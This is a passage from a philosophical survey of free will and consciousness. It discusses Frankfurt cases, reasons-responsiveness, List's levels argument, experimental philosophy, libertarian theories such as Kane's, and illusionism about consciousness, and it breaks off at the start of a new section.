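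Robert Kane, David Widerker and others objected that Black needs some way of knowing what Jones is about to decide. Perhaps Jones always frowns just before he decides to spare someone. If his not frowning guarantees that he will decide to shoot, then something earlier determined the decision, and incompatibilists will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not guarantee this, Jones might still decide to spare Smith at the last moment, before Black can act. So the example either assumes that a determined agent can be responsible or leaves Jones with an alternative.

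Pereboom replies with a case in which a sign must occur before the agent can choose otherwise, but the sign does not guarantee any particular choice. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Given his psychology, he could refrain only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He can give them that much attention, and doing so would not normally determine his choice. But a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would detect this level of attention and make him choose to cheat. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention, so he cheats without the device intervening, and nothing determined in advance that he would.

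Joe could still have paid more attention. Pereboom thinks this alternative is irrelevant, because Joe had no reason to believe that merely paying attention would clear him of blame. Critics answer that he is to blame for this lack of attention, which he could have avoided. The example makes it plausible that Joe's guilt does not depend on whether he could have made a different final choice, but it is less convincing as proof that someone could be guilty without ever having had a relevant alternative.

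### Wanting to want

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed an account of what makes an action a person's own, if it isn't the ability to do otherwise. People have desires to do things, and they also have desires about those desires. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition if they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants this second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can truly say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires wins. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Strictly speaking, his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether he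 wanted it to or not. But in Frankfurt's view, he takes the drug of his own free will and is responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

A deterministic brain could have desires arranged like this, but it is less clear why the arrangement matters so much. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires. The unwilling addict might also want to stop being so hard on himself, and we would need a reason to identify him with one of these wants and not the other. If each desire needs approval from a higher-order one, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that it ends when a person commits himself wholeheartedly to a desire and has no wish to reconsider.

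Watson preferred to identify people with their values, meaning what they judge worth doing. This is close to Plato's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato understood freedom as self-mastery, in which reason guides the rest of the soul, and thought that someone without it is a slave to his passions. But people also act freely against their own values. If Ted thinks he should drink less, does not want to act on his thirst, and gets the beer anyway, most of us would still hold him responsible. His responsibility seems to depend on whether he is *able* to respond to his reasons, even if he ignores them.

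### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility requires only what they call guidance control. Their example is Sally, a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right, and the instructor would have made the car turn right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control because she steers the car, but she lacks regulative control, which would include the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer's position is called semicompatibilism, which Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* defines as the view that determinism is compatible with the freedom responsibility requires, even if it is not compatible with the freedom to do otherwise.

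An agent has guidance control if the process that actually produces her action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, is her own and responds to reasons. In Frankfurt's example the mechanism is Jones's ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we ignore Black and ask what the same deliberation would have led Jones to do if his reasons had been different. Perhaps he would have spared Smith if he had seen a police officer.

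The difficult part is to say how responsive the mechanism must be. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. They consider three standards:

- **Strong responsiveness** would require that whenever Ted had sufficient reason to stay on the sofa, he would recognise it and stay. This asks too much, because nobody who knowingly gave in to temptation would be responsible.
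- **Weak responsiveness** would require only one possible situation in which he would stay for a sufficient reason. This asks too little. Ted would pass if he refused to pay exactly £1,000 for a beer but saw nothing wrong with paying £2,000.
- **Moderate responsiveness** requires regular receptivity but only weak reactivity. Ted must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people could understand, and some of these must be moral reasons. But there need be only one possible situation in which the same mechanism would lead him to act on a sufficient reason to stay.

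For the mechanism to be Ted's own, he must also have taken responsibility for it. Roughly, he must see himself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame, and he must have good evidence for this view.

Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to react to only one reason to do otherwise, because they think that if it can react to one, it can react to any. Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic man makes this doubtful. The man would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, but he would leave if it were on fire. By their standard he has enough control to deserve blame for missing the wedding, which seems harsh. A defender could require him to react to a wider range of reasons, but would then have to say how wide.

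Ted could meet the right standard, whatever it is, even if the laws of nature fixed his choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that we want our decisions to depend very reliably on our reasons, and that a deterministic mechanism might make this possible. Incompatibilists usually agree that responsiveness to reasons is necessary for freedom, but deny that it is enough.

### Dennett on the freedom worth wanting

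Daniel Dennett thought much of the fear of determinism comes from misleading pictures. In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), he discusses puppeteers, hidden jailers and evil neurosurgeons. They are frightening because they have plans for us and can adjust what they do if we resist. The past has no plans and cannot react, so it does not control us as a puppeteer would.

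Another fear is that determinism would make us like the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, which exaggerates how rigid these wasps are, she leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow and goes in to inspect it. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres, she puts it back and inspects the burrow again, and she may do this dozens of times. A person would soon notice the repetition and try something else. This difference between us and the wasp exists whether or not determinism is true. In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett argues that abilities of this kind evolved because they help animals avoid harm. A creature that sees a stone coming and ducks has avoided being hit, even if the laws of nature determined that it would duck.

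Dennett was less consistent about alternatives. In *Elbow Room* he used the story of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his views. Luther was taking full responsibility, so Dennett concluded that a free choice does not require the ability to choose otherwise. Later, he and Christopher Taylor argued that a determined agent does have alternatives in one sense. They discussed J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and is sure he could have holed it. To find out what he can do, we need to know how he does in slightly different conditions, because repeating the stroke in exactly the same conditions would reveal nothing about his skill.

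This is a good account of how we test abilities. An incompatibilist can grant that the golfer has the general skill and still ask whether he could have made the putt on this occasion.

### List's three conditions

List is more demanding than Dennett was in *Elbow Room*. In List's account, anyone or anything with free will must meet three conditions, and nothing else is needed:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
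- **Alternative possibilities:** more than one course of action is open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List thinks Luther could have renounced his views, but only by betraying his values, which he was not prepared to do. List rejects accounts on which saying that someone "can" do something means only that they would succeed if they tried, or that they have a general disposition to succeed. A pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata perfectly and still freeze at an audition, and in a clear sense she cannot play it then. For List, having an alternative must mean that doing otherwise is really possible.

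List argues that this is compatible with determinism, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a simple world can begin in only two microscopic states, a1 and a2. The laws take a1 to b and a2 to c. In psychological terms, a1 and a2 are the same state, A, in which Ted sits on the sofa, thirsty and undecided. They differ only in microscopic details, such as the positions of a few molecules in his brain. In the same terms, b is state B, in which Ted gets up, and c is state C, in which he stays where he is.

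| Level of description | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | a1 | b |
| Physical | a2 | c |
| Psychological | A | B |
| Psychological | A | C |

The two physical histories fit Lewis's definition of determinism because they are never alike at any time, but the two psychological histories don't, because both begin with A and then diverge. List counts an action as possible for an agent at a given time if the agent performs it in some psychological history that matches the actual one up to then. So while Ted is in A, he can either get up or stay, even though the laws of physics allow only one continuation of his actual microscopic state.

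Besides physicalism, this assumes only that more than one physical state can underlie the same psychological state, which most physicalists accept. The example therefore shows that physical determinism does not logically entail psychological determinism, though not that human psychology is indeterministic. List thinks it likely is, because genes, upbringing and social background seem only to make some actions more probable, but he accepts that deterministic laws of psychology would refute his view.

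### Is the openness only missing information?

Ted is in either a1 or a2. If he is in a1, he will get up, and a natural objection is that anyone who thinks he might stay doesn't know his exact state. Cyr and Gilley (2025) make this point in *No Easy Compatibilism* using a video game with the same structure. Two different strings of code produce the same game state, A, but one can lead only to B and the other only to C. The player believes she can bring about either, but if she looked at the code, she would rightly conclude that she had no choice.

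List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that indeterminism at the psychological level is a relation between psychological states, so facts about microscopic states cannot contradict it. He adds that there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have described a coherent world with infinitely many levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, in which no level could settle whether the world is deterministic.

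These replies justify calling the psychological description indeterministic, but they do not show that someone in a1 has the option of C in the sense that incompatibilists care about. As Cyr and Gilley point out, Ted's psychological state depends on his physical state at every moment. If we hold the whole physical past and the laws fixed, he has only one psychological future as well. To say that he could have stayed, List must let the physical past or the laws vary, which traditional compatibilists such as Lewis already defend. List regards the Consequence Argument as a category mistake because it concerns whether *agents* have a choice about *physical* facts. But it often makes sense to ask whether they do. For example, someone can have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider if she can put one there by pressing a button.

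A tossed coin's future is open in the same way as Ted's, because "the coin is spinning" also covers many microscopic states, some of which lead to heads and some to tails. List does not have to conclude that coins are free, because they have no goals or intentions. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) also distinguishes the options someone can choose among from the possible outcomes of a random process. He argues that we need the idea of choice only to explain agents.

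In one of List's examples, a passenger asks a taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to go to King's Cross, and both times he arrives where he wanted to go. A physical account of the two journeys would be extremely complicated and would probably leave out what they have in common. We can explain both easily if each driver understood the request, had other options and had a reason to comply. List argues that we should provisionally accept that something is real if our best explanations need it and it does not conflict with the rest of science. We can also describe a thermostat as choosing to switch the heating on, but a mechanical explanation works just as well, so that description gives us no reason to think that the thermostat makes choices.

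This argument strongly supports the reality of agents and their intentions, but gives less support to List's particular kind of possibility. Knowles agrees that to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, we need to know his options. These are roughly the flavours on sale, and we establish them before considering his tastes, which then help us narrow them down, ideally to one. But List counts as options only what is still possible once every psychological fact is fixed, including Freddy's tastes. Options of that kind seem to make prediction harder. And if psychologists discovered deterministic laws of behaviour, they would presumably be delighted, and would still talk about people's options.

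Knowles therefore suggests holding fixed everything about the situation except the person's will, which includes her character, values and desires. On this view, Ted could have stayed on the sofa if nothing outside his will ruled it out. This fits the way people make excuses, since "anyone would have done the same in my circumstances" can be a good excuse, but "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" never is. It also correctly implies that the woman under hypnosis can't go for a walk, because she is prevented by something outside her will. Sceptics will reply that Ted's will also has causes outside him. Still, Knowles's account seems better than List's at describing the options we have in mind when we praise, blame and predict.

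List's account also has to explain why Ted's choice is not just luck, if his psychological state left both options open. List answers that an agent can have several possible actions but endorse only one. The choice is not luck if he makes it because he endorses it, and would not have made it without that intention. This answer works well for Luther, but it is less helpful when someone is torn between two options and his state beforehand favours neither.

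### Does compatibilism change the subject?

Immanuel Kant called compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge", and many people still suspect that compatibilists keep the words "free will" but change their meaning. List accuses compatibilists who give up alternative possibilities of watering down the idea. *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, a critique of his own view, argues that he too talks past the traditional problem. These charges assume that the ordinary idea of free will is incompatible with determinism. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have tested this assumption by describing deterministic worlds to people without philosophical training.

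Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2006) asked participants to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Before a man called Jeremy is born, it correctly predicts that he will rob a bank on a certain date. In another scenario, the universe starts again and again from the same conditions, and a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace every time. Most participants said that Jeremy and Jill acted of their own free will and were to blame or morally responsible.

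Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) got different results when they asked a more general question. They described a Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and a Universe B, in which human decisions are an exception. Over 90% of participants thought our universe was more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked some participants whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In a further experiment, every participant judged a specific person, who had either cheated on his taxes or committed a rape.

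| Study | Deterministic scenario | Acted of own free will | Responsible or blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Nahmias and colleagues | Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Nichols and Knobe | People in general | Not asked | 14% |
| Nichols and Knobe | Bill kills his family | Not asked | 72% |
| Nichols and Knobe | A man cheats on his taxes | Not asked | 23% |
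| Nichols and Knobe | A man commits rape | Not asked | 64% |

Nichols and Knobe think that the general question shows what people really believe, and that anger at a terrible crime distorts their judgement. The contrast between tax evasion and rape supports this, because both cases involve a particular person, but later work does not. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people in several cultures are more willing to hold someone responsible in a concrete case than in the abstract, but emotional arousal does not seem to explain the difference. Jeremy's robbery is also not especially upsetting. It is just as possible that people judge better when they have a particular person to think about.

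Nahmias and colleagues suggest that many people misunderstand determinism to mean that a person's thoughts and desires have no effect on what he does. A strong majority of participants considered agents free and responsible when the researchers described their decisions as the result of earlier thoughts and desires, but fewer than 20% did when the researchers described the decisions as the result of events in the brain. This suggests that people object mainly to causes that leave out the mind. But a statistical analysis by David Rose and Nichols better supports the opposite order, in which people first conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is free and then infer that thoughts there have no effect.

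Participants may also fail to imagine a deterministic world. In a 2020 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, only 47% agreed that the agents in concrete deterministic cases could not have acted otherwise, and only 32% agreed in abstract cases. The researchers think people bring their belief in indeterminism into the story. If so, some apparently compatibilist answers are not about determinism. But someone who understands "could have" as Locke did would also say the agents could have acted otherwise, even while imagining the scenario correctly.

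People may also give incompatibilist answers because they believe in an immaterial soul and think determinism threatens it. Mark Carstensen and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this explanation in *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, whose title states the main result. List cites the paper to support the claim that people ordinarily think of a free choice as a fork in the road. That counts against compatibilists who say free will doesn't require alternatives, but it helps List only if ordinary people would accept forks that exist at the level of psychology but not of physics.

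People may also have a more complicated idea of free will than either side supposes. Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, introduces a book in which Andrew Latham argues that the ordinary concept is conditional. For example, people might think free will consists of undetermined choices if humans make any, and of something compatible with determinism if they do not. The same person could then sincerely give both kinds of answer.

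These results are too mixed for critics to show, by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "free will", that compatibilists have changed the subject. Even a clear result would carry limited weight. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares these judgements to people's intuitions about physics, which are often wrong even among those with scientific training. If most people were incompatibilists, compatibilists could reply that most people are mistaken about what their own practices of praise and blame require.

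## The case that free choices must be undetermined

Libertarians take the idea that an agent originates her actions more literally than anyone else in the debate. They think that for at least some choices, nothing that came before, inside or outside the person, was enough to bring the choice about. In antiquity, Epicurus held that atoms occasionally swerve from their usual paths, and many readers have supposed that he wanted the swerves to make room for free choice. Nobody knows how he thought this would work, and modern libertarians still have to explain how an undetermined event could be someone's own doing.

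The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* sorts their answers by what causes a free choice: events in the agent's mind that make the choice possible but not inevitable, the agent herself, or nothing. Robert Kane's example of a businesswoman can illustrate all three. On her way to an important meeting, she sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and call for help, but her ambition inclines her to keep walking. Suppose she stops.

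### Kane: two efforts at once

Kane argues in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem* that to be ultimately responsible for an action, you must be at least partly responsible for anything that fully explains it, including your own character. Strawson's Basic Argument has a similar premise, and Strawson concludes that this requirement leads to an infinite regress. Kane stops the regress with "self-forming actions", which have no sufficient cause and need not be common. Even if Luther could not have done otherwise when he defied the Church, he still acted of his own free will if earlier undetermined choices had helped make him the sort of man who would do so.

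Kane thinks free will requires more than indeterminism. He imagines a world in which God fixes everyone's motives and purposes but leaves their success partly to chance. An assassin in this world aims at the prime minister but kills an aide instead because of an undetermined twitch. The assassin could have done otherwise, but only by accident. Kane therefore requires that a self-forming choice be voluntary, intentional and rational whichever way it goes.

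The businesswoman meets this requirement because she wants to do both things. Kane suggests that two connected networks of neurons in her brain represent her reasons, one her reasons to help and the other her reasons to go on. Each creates noise that hinders the other, and it is undetermined which will reach the level of activity that amounts to a choice. She is making two efforts at once, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds in something she was trying to do.

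Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table in a rage. Even if chance events in his nerves could have weakened the blow, he can hardly blame chance when the table breaks. Similarly, three assassins with a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of hitting their targets are equally guilty if they all succeed.

It may seem irrational for the businesswoman to try to make two incompatible choices. Kane replies that both motives are part of who she is, and that she wants to give each a real chance. He claims only that the brain processes many things in parallel, not that she is aware of two efforts. A more serious difficulty is that her efforts must themselves be free if they are to make her choice free, just as the husband is responsible for the table because his *effort* to break it was free. Kane says that her earlier free choices influenced her efforts, but there were none before her first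 self-forming choice.

Kane and Alfred Mele suggest that responsibility builds up from small beginnings. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance that he would snatch it. This is plausible, but compatibilists can give the same account of how children become responsible. The account also does not explain how the boy's choice could make him even slightly responsible in the *ultimate* sense that Kane wants.

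### The agent as cause

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argued that nobody is responsible for an action if earlier events determined it, or if nothing caused it at all. For someone to be responsible, the agent, and not another event, must cause some event involved in the action. Chisholm starts from Aristotle's remark that a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Muscles also move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. But if the man is responsible, he himself caused one of these events, presumably one in his brain. On this view, the businesswoman causes a brain event that makes her stop, though she need not know anything about it, just as someone who picks up a staff moves air particles without knowing it.

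Chisholm says the difference between an agent's causing an event and the event just happening is that in the first case she caused it and in the second she did not. He adds that she did nothing else to cause it. He thinks the same puzzle arises whenever we say that one event caused another and did not merely come before it. He is right, but we can often test whether one event causes another by changing the first and watching the second. It is hard to see how anyone could test whether the agent herself, in addition to the events in her, caused something.

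Timothy O'Connor tries to explain how an agent-cause can act for reasons. On his account, the businesswoman causes her own intention to stop. Her wish to help makes her more likely to cause that intention but does not itself cause it. The wish still explains her decision if she had it beforehand and the intention she forms is to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that explanations elsewhere do not work like this. For example, dry brush can explain why lightning started a fire because the dryness helped cause the fire. Randolph Clarke avoids the problem by letting both the agent and her reasons cause the decision, as long as the reasons do not determine it.

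Helen Steward goes further than either of them, holding that *all* action, not just free choice, is incompatible with determinism. She argues that to act is to settle something, such as whether one's body will move, and that if the distant past had already settled it, the agent would have nothing left to settle. According to a review in Philosophy Now, Steward extends this view even to insects and spiders. Critics reply that an animal might settle how it moves even if earlier events determined that it would do so.

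Steward also sees nothing odd in a thing, rather than an event, being a cause, because stones and molecules are causes too. This makes agent causation less mysterious, but it also makes it less distinctive of agents. If an electron can be an undetermined source of what it does, being such a source is not what makes the businesswoman free. The difference may be that she acts for purposes, as compatibilists have long said.

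### Choices with no cause

Carl Ginet thinks the businesswoman's decision needs no cause of any kind. If earlier events caused it without determining it, he thinks, the outcome would depend on chance and not on her. He counts the decision as her action because it seems to her *as if* she is directly making it happen, a quality he calls "actish".

Suppose she would also like to impress a colleague walking behind her. Ginet has to explain how she could stop in order to help, and not in order to impress him, if neither desire caused her to stop. He answers that as she stops, she remembers her wish to help and intends her stopping to satisfy it, and she has no such intention about impressing her colleague. But if her wish to impress him actually caused her to stop, and her wish to help had no effect, she seems to be mistaken about her own reason. Ginet also accepts that someone could produce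 the actish feeling by stimulating her brain directly, and then it would hardly be her action.

There is also good evidence that everyday actions have causes. A man goes out to buy chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he would have stayed home, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. If free actions had to be uncaused, he would not be acting freely, and neither would most of us most of the time.

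### Replaying a choice

Van Inwagen is a libertarian, but he finds it very hard to see how an undetermined choice could be up to anyone. In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), he imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and that her choice is undetermined. After she has chosen, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in before her choice, and lets events run again. He does this a thousand times. The educational site Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes van Inwagen's figures, which count the original choice as well as the replays:

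| Replays | Truths | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 493 | 508 |

Anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance, with roughly even odds. Alice's original choice began from the same state as every replay, so it must have been a matter of chance too. It does not seem to help if Alice is an agent-cause, because God would then be replaying her causing of a decision, and about half the time she would cause the other one.

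Buchak points out in *Free Acts and Chance* that van Inwagen assumes, without justification, that the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle to a fixed value. The law of large numbers guarantees this for coins only because a coin has the same probability of landing heads on each toss, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has a fixed probability too. For all van Inwagen has shown, she might lie the first time, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90 times, tell the truth the next 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Pruss (2022) argues that even a settled proportion would not count against Alice's control. This also seems right, since we would expect someone with steady reasons on both sides to choose in fairly steady proportions.

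The problem remains even without the statistics. Two worlds could be exactly alike until the businesswoman decides, when she stops in one and walks on in the other. Nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, so it looks like luck. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish such a choice from an openly randomised outcome, which nobody would call an exercise of free will.

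Kane replies that the woman's effort is itself indeterminate and continues until she chooses, so chance does not take over when it ends. Nor does chance cause her choice. A vaccination lowers my risk of catching a disease, so if I catch it anyway, the vaccination did not make me ill. Similarly, the noise from her ambition made her less likely to stop, and her reasons and effort caused her to stop. This explains well why she stopped, but an equally good explanation would have been available if she had walked on, so we still do not know why she stopped *rather than* walked on.

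Agent-causalists reply that the two worlds differ in how she exercises her free will, and that this difference is not luck. If she is the cause, this at least identifies who decided. But it does not explain why she exercised her will one way rather than the other when everything about her was the same.

Libertarians can fairly object that they could not provide the complete advance explanation their critics ask for, because it would amount to determinism. But then it is unclear what indeterminism adds to the agent's control. It gives the businesswoman more than one possible future, which matters a great deal to anyone persuaded by the Consequence Argument, but no more power over which one happens. Kane concedes that it also makes her less likely to succeed in each of her efforts.

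### Mitchell's noisy brains

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives chance a more limited role in *Free Agents* (2023). Neurons are noisy, because the channels that let charged particles through their membranes open and close partly at random, and signals sometimes fail to cross from one neuron to the next. Mitchell concludes that the low-level physics of a brain does not fully fix what the animal will do. He argues that the organisation of the whole animal settles what the physics leaves open. Neurons respond to broad patterns of activity and ignore much of the molecular detail. Through evolution and learning, the effects of a pattern come to depend on what it means to the animal, for example that a predator is near, so on his account the animal's own reasons settle whether it runs.

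Mitchell also adopts William James's distinction between chance and choice. Noise can help determine which options occur to an animal, and the animal then selects among them according to its goals. Chance might affect whether the businesswoman thinks of ringing the office to say she will be late, but her values would determine whether she does it. Mele makes a similar proposal, in which it may be undetermined which beliefs come to mind while someone deliberates.

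This avoids luck at the moment of choice. But if the businesswoman's decision follows inevitably from the thoughts that came to her, and it was not up to her which thoughts came, then by the usual incompatibilist reasoning the decision was not up to her either. If the decision does not follow inevitably, the replay problem applies again.

Robert Sapolsky published *Determined* in the same month as Mitchell's *Free Agents*, and the two have debated each other. Sapolsky doubts that tiny random events in the brain could add up to any difference in behaviour, and he traces an animal's reasons to its genes and its past. Mitchell accepts that genes and the past influence each choice but denies that they fix it, and he thinks an organism's history gives it reasons of its own.

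Compatibilists can accept most of what Mitchell says and ask why he needs the noise. He thinks that if physics fixed every detail, an animal's reasons would make no difference to what it does. List's argument about levels, if it works, shows that reasons can make a difference even then. In *Beyond Mechanism*, Henry Potter and Mitchell (2025) argue that switching neurons on and off can show how behaviour comes about, but not why those neurons have the effects they do, which also depends on meaning and on the organism's history. This is a reasonable criticism of some neuroscience, but it does not favour indeterminism, because meaning and history could be causes in a deterministic world too.

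### What evidence could bear on the question?

Libertarians need indeterminism in the brain, and most of them need it at the moment of decision. Neurons rarely respond in exactly the same way to the same stimulus twice. But this variation might come from unmeasured differences, such as the positions of molecules, and those molecules might obey deterministic laws. To rule this out, experimenters would have to put a brain into exactly the same state twice, as God does in the thought experiment about Alice.

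Even if researchers could trace a decision to a single quantum event, that would not show the decision was undetermined, because Bohm's deterministic theory predicts the same statistics as textbook quantum mechanics. Experiments can still make particular libertarian theories more or less plausible. Kane suggests that inner conflict makes the brain unusually sensitive to tiny disturbances. Evidence that such disturbances average out before they can affect difficult choices would count strongly against his theory.

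Finding that undetermined events affect these choices would not show that people control the choices. The assassin's twitch may be as undetermined as the businesswoman's choice, and an engineer could connect a machine's decisions to a radioactive source without making the machine any freer. To explain how a person can control an undetermined choice, libertarians need a philosophical account like Kane's or O'Connor's. The dispute about luck is over whether any such account works.

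Some libertarians appeal instead to the experience of choosing as evidence that our choices are undetermined. Critics find it unbelievable that we could learn about the laws of nature from this experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we sometimes do learn about them from experience, since someone who feels herself falling can infer that the laws permit falling. But falling feels different from standing still, whereas a choice might feel the same whether or not microscopic events in the brain determined it.

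Van Inwagen thinks we have good reason to believe that people are sometimes morally responsible for what they do. If responsibility requires free will, and free will requires indeterminism, we can infer that some of our choices are undetermined without studying the brain. Someone less sure about responsibility could accept the same two conditions and suspend judgement about whether anyone is responsible until there is evidence that some choices are undetermined.

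## The case that consciousness is an illusion, and the replies

Libertarians who appeal to the experience of choosing assume that people can learn about their own minds by introspection, which means attending to what is in them. Illusionists about consciousness think introspection misleads people about what experience is. When Ted attends to his thirst, it seems to have a felt quality that only he can know directly. Illusionists say that he is thirsty, but that his thirst has no such quality.

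Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, named the view and compared it to disbelief in psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who sees an apparent case could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, look for a known force such as electromagnetism, or ask how the performer did the trick. Theories of consciousness divide in the same way. Radical realists, including dualists, think phenomenal consciousness is real and that we need new basic principles to explain it. Conservative realists think it is real and that existing science can explain it. Illusionists think it is not real and try to explain why it seems to be.

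### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Illusionists deny that anything has phenomenal properties, also called qualia, the qualities that supposedly make up what an experience is like for the person who has it. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) identifies irreducible subjectivity as their most important feature. Qualia would exist only for the person who has them, and no account of what her brain does could capture them.

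Illusionists accept that people have pains in the sense of complicated reactions to harm, which include changes in the body, the mind and behaviour, and that these pains matter. But they think nobody has pains in the sense of a simple awfulness that the sufferer knows immediately and that is distinct from all these reactions. They also accept that people see colours, enjoy the smell of coffee and talk about what these experiences are like. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this approach, said that of course consciousness exists, but it isn't what most people think it is.

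Many physicalists hold the milder view that phenomenal properties exist but lack some features people ascribe to them, such as being private or indescribable. Frankish calls this weak illusionism. He doubts that it is stable, because he cannot see what would remain of a felt quality without those features, except a brain state that people mistake for one.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that the milder view does not remove the hard problem, but for a different reason. Someone with no opinion about whether experience is private can still ask why there is something it is like to be us. To dismiss that question, an illusionist has to say there is nothing it is like to be us, in the relevant sense.

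Illusionists who say this still have to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. He thinks it is difficult but more manageable than the hard problem, because psychologists and neuroscientists can investigate how brains produce beliefs and reports. He does not claim that anyone has solved it.

### Strangeness as evidence of illusion

The features of experience that persuade dualists that it is non-physical persuade Frankish that phenomenal properties do not exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

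1. Phenomenal properties seem to resist physical explanation, and each person can detect only their own.
2. When something appears anomalous in this way, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
3. We could be mistaken in thinking that we have phenomenal properties.
4. So we probably are mistaken.

To support step 3, Frankish imagines a creature that has phenomenal properties but no inner representation of them, and so could not report, remember or care about them. So even if we have phenomenal properties, we can think about them only because our brains represent them, and representations can be inaccurate. We cannot use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate, and scientists who examine the brain from outside find no phenomenal properties.

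Step 2 is convincing about psychokinesis, partly because we know conjurors can fake it and have no better evidence that it happens. Whether it applies to experience depends on how good our evidence for experience is. Balog argues in *Illusionism's discontent* that we have stronger reasons to believe in qualia than in physicalism, and she would give up physicalism if the two conflicted. Frankish's argument is therefore only as strong as his case for step 3. Many realists reject that step because they think people know their experiences directly.

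### Explaining the belief without the experience

Many people say that it is hard to see how consciousness could be physical. Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why they say and think such things the meta-problem of consciousness. Since what people say is behaviour, he expects it to have an explanation in terms of brain mechanisms. He believes that consciousness is real and does not reduce to such mechanisms, but he thinks the best arguments for illusionism start from the meta-problem. One of them is a "debunking" argument:

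1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness itself.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

We reason similarly about UFOs. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that any exist, their belief gives us no reason to think that any do. Philosophers often support the first premise with zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without phenomenal consciousness. A zombie Ted would insist that his thirst had a felt quality. Processes in his brain would explain why, and the same processes take place in the real Ted.

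Chalmers answers that "independent" can mean several things. Someone could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing only events in my brain, without mentioning the table, and the same events could occur in a hallucination. But if a table caused those events, my belief is justified. The second premise is plausible only if consciousness neither causes our beliefs about it nor is part of anything that does, and a solution to the meta-problem would not establish that.

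The argument therefore has little force against physicalists who think that pain is a brain state, because an explanation that includes this brain state already includes pain. It is a much greater threat to dualists who think that experiences have no physical effects. Chalmers offers these dualists another reply, that people's direct acquaintance with their experiences justifies their belief in them, whatever caused the belief. But he admits that if brain processes would have led Ted to talk about felt qualities even if he had none, it seems a lucky coincidence that he is right. Chalmers thinks realists can best avoid this problem by showing that consciousness plays a causal role in those processes, though nobody has yet shown how it could.

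Even a complete solution to the meta-problem might not settle the dispute. White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that supporters of each main position can explain in their own way why people find consciousness puzzling, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is correct.

Neither argument for illusionism has a premise about determinism. The debunking argument requires only that physical processes can explain what people say and believe about consciousness. Many dualists accept this, so the requirement is weaker than physicalism. The argument from strangeness relies more heavily on physicalist assumptions, because it counts resistance to physical explanation as a reason to doubt that something exists. But illusionism does not imply physicalism. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia accepts illusionism and rejects physicalism.

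### How a brain could produce the illusion

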